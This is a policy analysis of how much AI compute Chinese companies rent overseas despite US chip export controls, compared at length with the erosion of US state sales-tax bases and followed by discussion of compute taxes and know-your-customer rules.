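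His colleague Nick Corvino then tried to check the total from the other side, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and asked how many chips it would take. Running finished models for users would need about 237,000 H100e working continuously. If the chips assigned to this are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them. With another 128,000 for training, he got about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has ever acquired are in operation at a given moment, the rest being in transit, in reserve or between jobs:

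558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This is almost exactly Zakaria's total, and the two did not compare their work until they had finished. The match is still weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's total depends heavily on the percentage he assumed. Assuming 10 per cent, which he considers possible, would have given 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to allow for idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. The number in use would be about 271,000, made up of 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training (his 298 million chip-hours a year, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that by 20 per cent gives only about 1.4 million. So Corvino's calculation is weak evidence for Zakaria's total, and even weaker evidence about the rented part.

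### Smuggled chips and owned chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the best-known estimate of smuggling, puts the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is close to King's 670,000 only by coincidence, since Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China and left out rented ones.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first started from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totalled almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent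 plausible. The resulting median was about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

Some chips could belong in either the smuggling estimate or the rental one. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 or so as about 111,000 H100 equivalents, well over a third of the total computing power alleged on its list, although its model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. If they are in an unidentified data centre in Malaysia and serving Chinese customers, they are rented chips, and adding a smuggling estimate to a rental estimate could count them twice.

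Smuggling can leave traces in trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. We would expect a gap like this if smugglers concealed shipments leaving Malaysia, though it does not prove that they did. Renting produces no such discrepancy because the chips stay in the data centre.

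Ownership is easier to estimate than rental. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's stock of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled and rented ones. Zakaria's figures for the same three suppliers come to about 1.16 million H100e, and he adds some 200,000 from smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon.

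A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The figure is hard to interpret. It would be about 1.6 million H100e if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, or about 0.8 million if the speaker meant 8-bit.

### The choice of denominator

Whether 670,000 H100e is a lot depends on what one divides it by.

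| Denominator | Size (H100e) | 670,000 as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million | 3 |
| Chips available to rent (King's upper bound) | 9 million | 7 |
| Chips China owns, without smuggled ones | about 1.1 million | 61 |
| Chips China owns, with smuggled ones | about 2 million | 34 |
| Everything Chinese companies can use, rented chips included | about 2.7 million | 25 |

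King writes that renting could already be raising China's compute by over 60 per cent. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a much smaller increase, because it describes 660,000 H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which puts that total near 2 million. Smuggled chips seem to account for the difference. King uses Epoch AI's ownership data, which show about 1.1 million H100e, and renting 670,000 more would add about 61 per cent. Adding the smuggled chips to the same 1.1 million gives roughly the 2 million total. Neither source gives this explanation, but the arithmetic fits it well.

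The larger total is the better baseline for judging what renting adds to China's capabilities, because a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one, although ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service it. On these figures, renting added about a third to what China had at the end of 2025. King also reports that ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million would mean an increase of at least 80 per cent. But Zakaria's own figures for the other three sources add up to about 1.8 million, which would make the increase about 56 per cent.

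All of these percentages are based on H100e, a measure that ignores memory. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the US limits of the time, and they count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. Renting therefore matters less for serving users than the percentages suggest, and probably more for training.

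None of these denominators is quite right for measuring leakage. The ideal denominator would be all the restricted compute that Chinese companies would have obtained without the controls. Nobody can observe that quantity, but two companies' applications to BIS hint at its size. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's November 2026 analysis, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those two companies alone wanted to buy about as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies were renting.

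### Growth during 2026

The figures from King and Epoch AI are based on chips sold or smuggled by the end of 2025, and the amount rented has grown since. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projected before the November rule that Chinese companies would be able to use about 1 million H100e in overseas data centres at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP put China's total from all sources at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. The rented share would have risen from about 22 per cent to about 32 per cent. The 2027 forecast is now mainly useful as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule.

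IFP's total of 4.6 million H100e for 2026 looks somewhat high. China might acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s that year, or 800,000 H100e, with a plausible range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300s. Together with the roughly 2 million H100e it had at the end of 2025 and another 1 million rented, that makes 3.8 million. Reaching 4.6 million would require acquisitions at the very top of the range.

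ChinaTalk's November analysis, which uses a new model, estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, compared with more than a third in April. The amount rented did not fall. ChinaTalk now puts it at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies that China's total compute is around 6 million, over twice the April figure. The rented share rises to a third when ChinaTalk counts only the compute that could train the most advanced AI models.

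Press reports since the rule came out have put the rented share at a fifth, a quarter or a third, but these figures do not all measure the same thing. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's figure of nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing a further fifth. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites IFP's forecast of roughly one-third by the end of 2027. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the share was already about 30 per cent.

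Data on individual sites suggest that the earlier estimates were too high when they were made. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's tracking of data centres, found that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the total rented stock was 1.2 million H100e in November, it can have been only about 500,000 at the start of the year. That is less than King's lower bound and about half of Zakaria's April estimate. Both estimates may have included chips that were on order or not yet installed. Planned leases can also fall through. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but it withdrew in early November after US officials objected.

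The site data are also uncertain, because ChinaTalk had to infer who the tenants are. About 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that it links to Chinese companies is at three sites in Johor. The operator DayOne runs two of them and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. This is very likely correct, but a mistake about any one of the three sites could change the total by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

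Electricity provides another rough check on the estimate of 1.2 million H100e. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, expected Chinese cloud companies' overseas leasing to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses about 945 H100e per megawatt for a typical mix of recent Nvidia chips, so 2 gigawatts could power about 1.9 million H100e. The true number is probably lower, because some of the power goes to cooling and ordinary servers and some of the leased space may still be empty. Even so, the calculation gives some reason to think that the 1.2 million estimate is not too high.

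### What a rented cluster can train

The compute used in a training run is

C = N × P × U × T

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each in operations per second, U is the utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice) and T is the length of the run in seconds.

INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia make a convenient example. Epoch AI rates a GB200, one of the Blackwell models, at 2.53 H100e, which works out at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 90 days would come to

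2,304 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

or roughly 2 × 10²⁵. With the slightly lower rating of 36,000 TPP a chip, which gave 5,250 H100e for this cluster earlier, the result is 1.6 × 10²⁵. Utilisation matters more: at 30 per cent the run would yield 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50 per cent 2.2 × 10²⁵.

INF Tech's cluster could train a model that was among China's best two years ago, and do so several times a year, though Tan considers a cluster of this size orders of magnitude too small to train a frontier model. The older model is DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. INF Tech's cluster provides about 140,000 H100e-hours a day, so it could match that in 20 days. Corvino suspects that Chinese labs under-report and multiplies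 DeepSeek's figure by 1.5, which would raise the time to 30 days.

INF Tech's cluster is tiny compared with the computing power of today's leading American developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 300 times as much. No lab puts its whole fleet into one training run, but if OpenAI used a tenth of its fleet for 90 days at the same utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 30 times what INF Tech's cluster could do in that time, and the cluster would need over seven years to match it. A run on a third of OpenAI's fleet would be about 100 times as large as one on the cluster.

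So Tan is right that nobody could train a current frontier model on these chips in a reasonable time, though "orders of magnitude" may overstate the gap for a single run. ChinaTalk's model, however, counts any cluster of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier work, a threshold INF Tech's cluster just exceeds. That threshold seems too low for a single training run, but developers also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, and a cluster of this size would work well for those.

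Chips concentrated at three sites in Johor are much more useful for training than the same number scattered across a hundred small providers. Chinese companies can probably train large models on rented chips despite latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. During training the chips exchange data constantly with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. In April ChinaTalk doubted that such training was possible because of latency, but its November analysis treats rented clusters as training capacity.

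Reporting from China supports the later view. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, many Chinese labs have trained their models in data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. Industry insiders say clusters built from smuggled chips fall far short of what training requires. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could have got Blackwells only by renting or smuggling, and DePue's evidence does not show which.

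### What nobody measures

The most useful figure would be the share of each provider's capacity that goes to Chinese customers. King believes that if providers track it, they do not tell the public or the US government. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies and got no answer. He thinks the least understood part of the market is the neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for capacity, but does not know how many neoclouds agreed. Tan's Carnegie Endowment article acknowledges that renting inside the United States is also largely undocumented.

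There are also no published figures on how much customers use the chips they rent. All the estimates above count chips, but a company that rents 10,000 and keeps them busy gets more computing done than one that reserves 20,000 and leaves most idle. Outsiders also cannot tell how much rented time goes into training new models and how much into running existing ones.

The US government began collecting some information on rented computing power in August 2026, when BIS's enforcement staff started listing the countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, attributes the review to a series of strong Chinese models, most recently Moonshot's Kimi K3. The review began a few days after the White House official's post accusing Moonshot. By then, the Commerce Department had shelved several of its own draft rules, including one to limit chip sales to Malaysia and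 Thailand.

A list of countries could help BIS decide where to send investigators, but the agency would need the providers' records to learn how many chips Chinese companies rent and what they do with them. If ChinaTalk's site data are right, Malaysia would dominate any ranking by capacity. The department had already singled out Malaysia in the draft it shelved.

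## The comparison with sales tax lost as spending moves to services

American states have a problem like BIS's. They designed their sales taxes in the 1930s for goods that customers carry away, but services now make up more than two-thirds of consumer spending, and the taxes don't cover most of them. The comparison is useful because economists can measure the lost revenue from public records of tax collections, whereas estimates of rented compute depend on press reports and guesswork. It has limits, mainly because a tax and a ban do different things.

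### Why sales taxes miss services

Forty-five US states levy a sales tax, a percentage that shops add to the price and hand over to the state. The tax base, meaning the total value of the transactions taxed, comes mostly from sales of movable physical goods, which lawyers call tangible personal property. *The Retail Sales Tax in a New Economy* (Mikesell and Kioko, 2018) traces this to the Great Depression, when property tax revenue had collapsed, states needed money quickly, and services were a much smaller part of the economy than they are today. Officials also doubted that they could collect tax on services, because many sellers were small and informal, and a service leaves no stock of goods for an auditor to check. Governments similarly chose to control AI chips because customs officers can count them.

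Spending on services has since outgrown spending on goods. *Taxing Goods and Services in a Digital Era* (Agrawal and Fox, 2020) puts services at about a quarter of consumption when states began adopting sales taxes, 53.5 per cent in 1979 and 69 per cent in 2019. A state that taxed every good and no services would have taxed 46.5 per cent of consumer spending in 1979 and 31 per cent in 2019. Its tax base would have shrunk by a third as a share of spending, with no change in the law and no tax evasion.

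In practice, states exempt many goods and have gradually added services. In 1971, according to Mikesell and Kioko, 26 states taxed no services, 17 taxed a selection and two taxed services generally. By 2018, three taxed none, 38 taxed a selection and four taxed them generally. The selections can look arbitrary. Kentucky's additions in 2018, for example, included pet grooming, bowling centres and limousine services. States usually leave professional services untaxed.

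Sales tax applies to rented goods but tends to miss use without possession. The Californian law that Mikesell and Kioko quote covers property that is "sold, leased, or rented", so it applies to someone who rents a machine and takes it away. In a 2017 survey that Agrawal and Fox reproduce, 45 states taxed the rental of a video to watch at home, 27 taxed a downloaded film and 18 taxed a streamed one. Before 19 November 2026, export controls made nearly the same distinction, between shipping a leased server to a customer and letting the customer use it over a network.

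### How much of the base has gone

Economists usually measure a sales tax's breadth as its base divided by the personal income of the state's residents. They work out the base by dividing the revenue by the tax rate. A state that collects $6 billion at 6 per cent must have taxed $100 billion of sales, and if its residents earn $250 billion, the breadth is 40 per cent.

Mikesell and Kioko put average breadth at 49.0 per cent in 1970 and 37.3 per cent in 2016, a fall of 24 per cent. In *Modernizing State Sales Taxes*, a guide from the Tax Foundation think tank, Walczak uses a narrower definition of sales taxes and finds a larger fall of about a third, from 45 per cent of personal income in the late 1970s to between 29 and 31 per cent in the 2010s. Breadth stayed in this range for 13 years before rising slightly in 2022, so the fall took about three decades and had largely stopped by 2009.

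Brookings' *The history and future of the retail sales tax* (2018), a summary of Mikesell and Kioko's paper, gives a smaller figure of 20 per cent. It comes from a separate calculation, which applies the list of things a typical state now taxes to household spending in every year since 1970. The resulting base shrank by about 20 per cent relative to its 1970 level, which is roughly the effect of changes in spending alone. The actual fall was 24 per cent, which suggests that changes in spending caused most of the loss and new exemptions for things like food and clothing caused the rest. The split is rough because the calculation leaves out business purchases, which make up about 40 per cent of the real base. The base would have grown by about 11 per cent if states had taxed all household services, but shrunk by 8 per cent if they had taxed all except health care and education.

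Walczak's figures for average sales tax breadth, 49.98 per cent for 2000 and 34.78 per cent for 2022, can't be read as a trend, because Mikesell calculated the first and the Tax Foundation the second. The figure for 2000 is also higher than the one Mikesell and Kioko give for 1970, although they describe an almost constant decline, so the methods evidently differ.

Walczak also estimates what the narrow base costs. Americans consumed $17.5 trillion of goods and services in 2022, but states could not have taxed all of it. The total includes the notional rent that homeowners "pay" themselves, for example, and federal law protects Medicare spending. Without such items, and without health care and education, $10.1 trillion was left, of which states taxed $5.2 trillion. Taxing the rest at current rates would have raised about $290 billion, or $225 billion if groceries stayed exempt. The larger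 figure is easy to check:

($10.1 trillion − $5.2 trillion) × 6.01% ≈ $294 billion

States collected about $259 billion from household consumption that year, less than half of what a broad tax at the same rates would have raised. The $225 billion and $290 billion figures include exempt goods, so the revenue lost on services alone (outside health care and education) must be lower.

### Unpaid tax on remote sales

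States also lose revenue because people do not pay tax they owe. A resident who buys a taxable item from an out-of-state seller without paying sales tax normally owes her own state a use tax at the same rate, but few people pay it. Until 2018, the Supreme Court's decision in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992) prevented states from making a seller collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence in the state. The alternative was to pursue millions of buyers for small sums, which states mostly did not try to do.

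Agrawal and Fox cite a study of businesses in Washington State that shows how much tax compliance depends on who has to pay. Businesses failed to pay 14.9 per cent of the use tax they owed as buyers, but only 0.9 per cent of the sales tax they collected as sellers. Households almost certainly did much worse on use tax, since states rarely audit them for it.

Estimates of the total loss varied widely. Mikesell and Kioko report a Government Accountability Office estimate of 2 to 4 per cent of potential revenue for 2016, and another estimate of about 5.2 per cent for 2012. A third, which included mail-order shopping, was above 9 per cent. States collected about $288 billion in sales tax in 2016, so a loss of 2 to 9 per cent of potential revenue would have been roughly $6 billion to $28 billion.

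In June 2018 the Supreme Court overturned the physical-presence rule by five votes to four, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. South Dakota had required sellers to collect its tax if they made more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions in the state in a year, and most states soon passed similar laws. The revenue gains were modest, partly because many of the biggest online sellers, including Amazon, were already collecting the tax. Agrawal and Fox found that newly registered sellers contributed about 2.5 per cent of local sales tax revenue in Tennessee. A study of several states that they cite found that the new rules for sellers raised state revenue by about 3.5 per cent, and that rules for online marketplaces raised it by about as much again.

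*Wayfair* changed who collects tax on taxable sales, but it did not reduce the larger loss, because services that a state had never taxed remained untaxed.

### How states tax cloud services

Cloud computing is even less like the physical goods for which states wrote their sales tax laws. In the 2017 survey, 46 states taxed ready-made software, 33 taxed software that customers download, and 14 generally taxed software as a service, which customers use on the provider's machines. Only seven taxed the rental of raw computing capacity (IaaS). Eight taxed "virtual computing capacity", which the survey asked about separately. A few of these states apply a tax other than the sales tax.

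States reach these results in different ways. Some broaden the definition of tangible property, and 28 count ready-made software as tangible. Others list the digital products they tax and have to amend the list as new ones appear. North Carolina, for example, added digital newspapers and greeting cards in 2019. Hawaii, New Mexico and South Dakota tax most consumer services and many digital ones, while Georgia, Nevada and Oklahoma tax few or no digital transactions. The 2017 counts are therefore a better guide to the general pattern than to any state's current law.

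Cloud rentals also have no obvious place of consumption. If a company with engineers in five states rents servers in a sixth, more than one state could claim to be the place of use. Agrawal and Fox mention proposals to divide the tax base between the places of use, or to tax such sales where the seller is. BIS has a similar difficulty when the chips are in Johor, the customer's headquarters is in Beijing and the provider is perhaps in Singapore.

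### Three kinds of leak

Leakage is the part of an activity that a rule is meant to cover but doesn't. Sales taxes and chip controls leak in the same three ways.

| Kind of leak | Sales tax | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exclusion: the rule does not cover the transaction | A streamed film in a state that taxes only goods | Renting from an independent provider before 19 November 2026 |
| Non-payment or evasion: the rule applies, but people break it | Unpaid use tax on a mail-order sofa | Smuggling chips into China |
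| Relocation: the activity moves to a place the rule does not cover | A restaurant meal across the border, in a state without sales tax | A Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore before November 2023 |

Some cases combine two of these. A shopper from Massachusetts who buys a television in New Hampshire, which has no sales tax, has relocated the purchase. She owes use tax once she takes it home, and if she doesn't pay, she is also evading tax. Before 19 November 2026, a rented cluster in Johor combined relocation with exclusion, since neither the import nor the rental ordinarily needed a licence.

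The three leaks need different fixes. A legislature can end an exclusion only by rewriting the rule. States had the most success against non-payment when they put the duty on sellers, who are fewer than buyers and keep better records. They deal with relocation by taxing purchases where the buyer lives, regardless of where the seller is. BIS took a similar approach in 2023 when it began to consider where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is why the table gives a date for the Singapore data centre. By the same logic, more inspectors at ports might reduce smuggling but would not affect renting.

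Legal exclusions from sales tax cost about $290 billion in 2022, while non-payment on remote sales cost perhaps $6 billion to $28 billion in 2016. The years do not match, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of ten times or more. For chips, the smuggled and rented amounts are much closer. About 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate, and probably between 500,000 and 1 million were rented.

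Renting and smuggling chips are also connected. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips has a stronger reason to smuggle them, so closing the legal route could increase smuggling, and the net reduction in compute would be smaller than the amount previously rented. The tax leaks are not connected in this way, because a household that has to pay tax on a sofa does not respond by having more haircuts.

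### The comparison in numbers

No published source seems to compare the two leaks numerically, so the comparison here is a new calculation from other people's estimates. The chip figures use King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e for the amount rented.

| What leaked | Denominator | Percentage | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points of personal income (Walczak) | The sales tax base in the late 1970s, 45 per cent of income | 33 | Late 1970s to 2010s |
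| 11.7 percentage points of personal income (Mikesell and Kioko) | The sales tax base in 1970, 49.0 per cent of income | 24 | 1970 to 2016 |
| $4.9 trillion of untaxed consumption (Walczak) | Consumption that states could tax, $10.1 trillion | 49 | 2022 |
| 670,000 H100e of rented chips | AI chips sold worldwide, 20 million H100e | 3 | 2022 to 2025 |
| 670,000 H100e of rented chips | Chips China had, smuggled ones included, about 2 million H100e | 34 | End of 2025 |

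The 33 per cent in the first row and the 34 per cent in the last measure different things, so their closeness doesn't mean the leaks are equal. The sales tax figure is the share of the tax base that disappeared, while the chip figure is an increase relative to what one buyer already had.

A fairer comparison would divide rented compute by what the controls withheld, which is the amount Chinese companies would have bought without them minus the amount they bought legally. The first number has to be a guess. Suppose that Chinese companies would have bought 15 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, or 3 million. ChinaTalk's April estimate is that they legally bought foreign chips worth about 460,000, so rentals would have replaced

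670,000 ÷ (3,000,000 − 460,000) ≈ 26%

of what the controls withheld. If they would have bought 30 per cent of world supply, or 6 million, the result is only 12 per cent. The estimate of rentals matters about as much. With ChinaTalk's April figure of about 1,026,000 H100e, the two results are 40 and 19 per cent, and with the 500,000 that its later site data imply for the start of 2026, they are 20 and 9 per cent.

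On most of these assumptions, renting weakened the chip controls less than the shift to services and other changes weakened the sales tax, but it did so much faster. The Tax Foundation's measure of the sales tax base shrank by about 1.3 per cent a year for three decades. The first broad chip controls date from October 2022, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that the amount rented more than doubled between January and November 2026.

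### A shrinking base and a broken ban

States coped with the erosion fairly well, because they could raise their rates. According to Brookings, the average rate rose from 3.5 per cent in 1970 to 5.7 per cent in 2015. Multiplying rate by breadth gives a rough idea of revenue as a share of personal income:

1970: 3.5% × 49.0% ≈ 1.7%

2015–16: 5.7% × 37.3% ≈ 2.1%

So the tax brought in slightly more relative to income than before, although its base had shrunk by a quarter. People who mainly buy goods paid for this, and the higher rate gives everyone more reason to avoid the tax. Mikesell and Kioko warn that compliance may become very difficult at rates much above 10 per cent, which some places are approaching once local taxes are included. But the shift in spending to services such as streaming did not wipe out any state's sales tax revenue.

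Regulators cannot offset a banned buyer's chip rentals in this way, because the ban already forbids all sales to that buyer. BIS could lower the performance threshold above which a chip needs a licence or add countries to the rule, but that would burden other customers and still leave renting outside the rule.

A small leak can also do more damage to a chip ban than to a sales tax. If 3 per cent of a tax base goes untaxed, the state loses about 3 per cent of its revenue, whoever the buyers are. A chip ban can fail when a very small share of the world's chips gets through, if those chips reach the buyer it was meant to stop and are close enough together to work as a group. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 174,000 H100e, would be enough for a very large training run. King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e is nearly four times as much. A quarter of that, less than 1 per cent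 of world supply, would have been about enough for a similar run if Chinese companies had it running in one place.

This argument is sometimes applied too broadly. It would be decisive if the controls were meant only to prevent a single large training run, but they are also meant to slow Chinese developers down. Every extra thousand chips lets those developers run somewhat more experiments and serve somewhat more users, so the damage to this second goal grows roughly in proportion to the number of extra chips they can use.

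Concentration also helps regulators. Unpaid use tax was spread over millions of households that no state could afford to audit. If ChinaTalk's site data are right, nearly all the rented capacity abroad is at three sites in Johor, so an agency with authority over those sites could deal with most of the problem. The Washington State figures also suggest that putting the duty on sellers works well. They may slightly overstate how well it would work for cloud providers, because a shop that collects sales tax usually keeps its customer, whereas a cloud provider that enforces a ban loses one. A provider that depends on one customer as heavily as Datasection does would have far more to lose than a furniture shop.

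### Taxes on chips and on computing

Renting gets round a ban on selling chips to a particular buyer, but it does not get round a tax on chips. Suppose that a provider pays $64,000 for a chip and its share of the server, as Datasection did, and that the purchase carries a 6 per cent tax, or $3,840. If customers rent the chip for 80 per cent of the hours in five years, the provider has about 35,000 hours over which to recover the tax:

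$3,840 ÷ 35,040 hours ≈ $0.11 an hour

If a cloud provider pays sales tax on a chip, in a competitive market it will eventually pass most of the tax on in the rent, including to a customer in Shanghai. The renter escapes the tax only if the provider buys the chip in a place that doesn't levy it. A ban aimed at one buyer adds nothing to the rent, because the provider isn't banned, pays the normal price for the chip and can rent it out at the normal rate.

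According to Mikesell and Kioko, 36 states fully exempted manufacturing machinery from sales tax in 2018, up from 13 in 1970. Many states, including Virginia, also exempt data-centre equipment. A state that exempts the chip when the provider buys it, and also leaves IaaS untaxed, collects no sales tax on either transaction. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the tax. A sales tax is meant to fall on households, and most customers for rented chips are businesses. Walczak argues that taxing business purchases makes consumers pay several times over, since each firm in the chain adds the tax to its price. On that view the exemption is correct, and the leak occurs only if the household at the end of the chain buys an untaxed service, such as a chatbot subscription. For chip controls, by contrast, the business that rents chips to train a model is the customer that matters.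 Virginia's exemption also lowers costs for a Chinese business that rents chips there.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), two economists, apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI. They regard a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital, and they think it discourages investment and should wait until AI systems themselves own much of the economy. A tax on the use of computing, or on AI-generated text and images, works as a consumption tax if it falls on final consumers, and they consider it suitable now. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares taxing AI hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at the AI company Anthropic.) *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht 2026) describes their distinction as one between a stock (the existing chips) and a flow (the output those chips produce).

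The distinction between stock and flow helps explain the cloud loophole. Export controls restrict who may hold the stock of chips, but a training run uses the flow of computing from them, so BIS needed a rule about the flow. The flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood favour could not replace such a rule, because it exempts business use, which would include training. The tax is meant to raise revenue efficiently, not to keep chips from anyone.

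Taxing the flow requires a unit of measurement. *Position* (2026) argues for tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, over computing operations. It accepts that operations may be easier to audit but considers them a poor guide to economic value. A more efficient model might produce the same website with a tenth of the operations, which would cut the tax by nine-tenths. For a rule about training large models, operations would probably be the better unit, because regulators want to know how many were used and a finished model's output reveals little about that.

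The most detailed American proposal to tax computing comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper that the committee's Democratic staff published in August 2026, would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators in the United States at a low single-digit rate. It would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of their full equipment costs.

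Gross receipts are easy to manipulate when the operator and the customer are the same company or have close financial ties. The staff therefore propose a minimum, calculated from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on its actual receipts or on this minimum, whichever was higher. They suggest the minimum could apply, for example, to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any data centre where more than half the capacity is used by a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. They want it to cover, among other arrangements, contracts in which a large company agrees to lease all of a data centre's servers for many years before the data centre is built.

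BIS faces a similar problem with long leases, and it now interprets its 2023 rule as setting the same threshold of "more than half". Tax lawyers and export-control officials arrived separately at this test for when a tenant resembles an owner. The tax version would also count financing and guarantees that amount to control, which would help classify deals like INF Tech's.

The main objection to such taxes is that computing would move abroad. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, note that Wyden's plan does not reach data centres abroad and could push investment there. Albrecht expects that a US tax on computing would send training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. Neither estimates how much would move. A 3 per cent tax on a $1.2 billion contract, the amount reported for Tencent, would be $36 million in Virginia and nothing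 in Osaka. That seems small beside differences in the cost of power and land, but it could take a large part of the operator's profit. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4 per cent tax on receipts can equal 40 per cent of net income, as it would at a 10 per cent profit margin. The white paper proposes to tax data centres in space but leaves the treatment of foreign ones open.

Such a tax could also produce information that enforcers of chip controls lack. To apply the more-than-half test, the tax authority would have to know how much of each data centre every large customer uses, and on whose behalf. No US agency now collects this information systematically, and tax confidentiality might prevent BIS from seeing it. It would also cover only data centres in the United States, whereas most of the Chinese rentals that analysts have found are in Malaysia.

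## Identifying the customer

Any rule on who may rent chips, or any tax on renting them, depends on knowing whom a customer is acting for. The usual way to find out is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a business to establish who its customers are and who owns or controls them. Banks have had such duties for decades, but identifying the customer is harder for cloud providers because one rental can involve several companies in several countries.

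### Four parties a rule can name

"Customer" ordinarily means whoever signs the contract with the provider. The end user is whoever runs programs on the chips, which may be another company. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns a large share of the customer, commonly 25 per cent or more, or has substantial control over it. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

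Suppose a provider rents 5,000 chips to a company in Singapore. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the Singapore company, and a technology company in Beijing owns the holding company. The Beijing company's founder, a Canadian citizen, owns 40 per cent of its shares, and thousands of small investors own the rest. The Singapore company sublets all the chips to a drug developer in Munich.

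| Party the rule names | Who that is here | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Singapore company | Singapore |
| End user | The drug developer | Germany |
| Beneficial owner | The founder | Canada, by citizenship |
| Ultimate parent | The technology company | China |

Only a rule that names the ultimate parent treats this rental as Chinese, although no Chinese company is using the chips. If instead a German group rented the chips and sublet them to a laboratory in Beijing, only a rule that names the end user would treat the rental as Chinese. A regulator that worries about both ownership and use therefore has to name at least two of the four parties. Alibaba got access to Megaspeed's chips through a similar pair of companies in Singapore and the Cayman Islands.

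The US Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 licence requirement for shipping chips depends on who the buyer and its ultimate parent are. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act instead covers access by companies "located or headquartered" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and by anyone under those countries' jurisdiction, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under that wording, the bill would cover engineers who logged in from Beijing but might not cover people working in Singapore for a Chinese company's subsidiary there.

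### A KYC scheme step by step

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme for the largest cloud customers.

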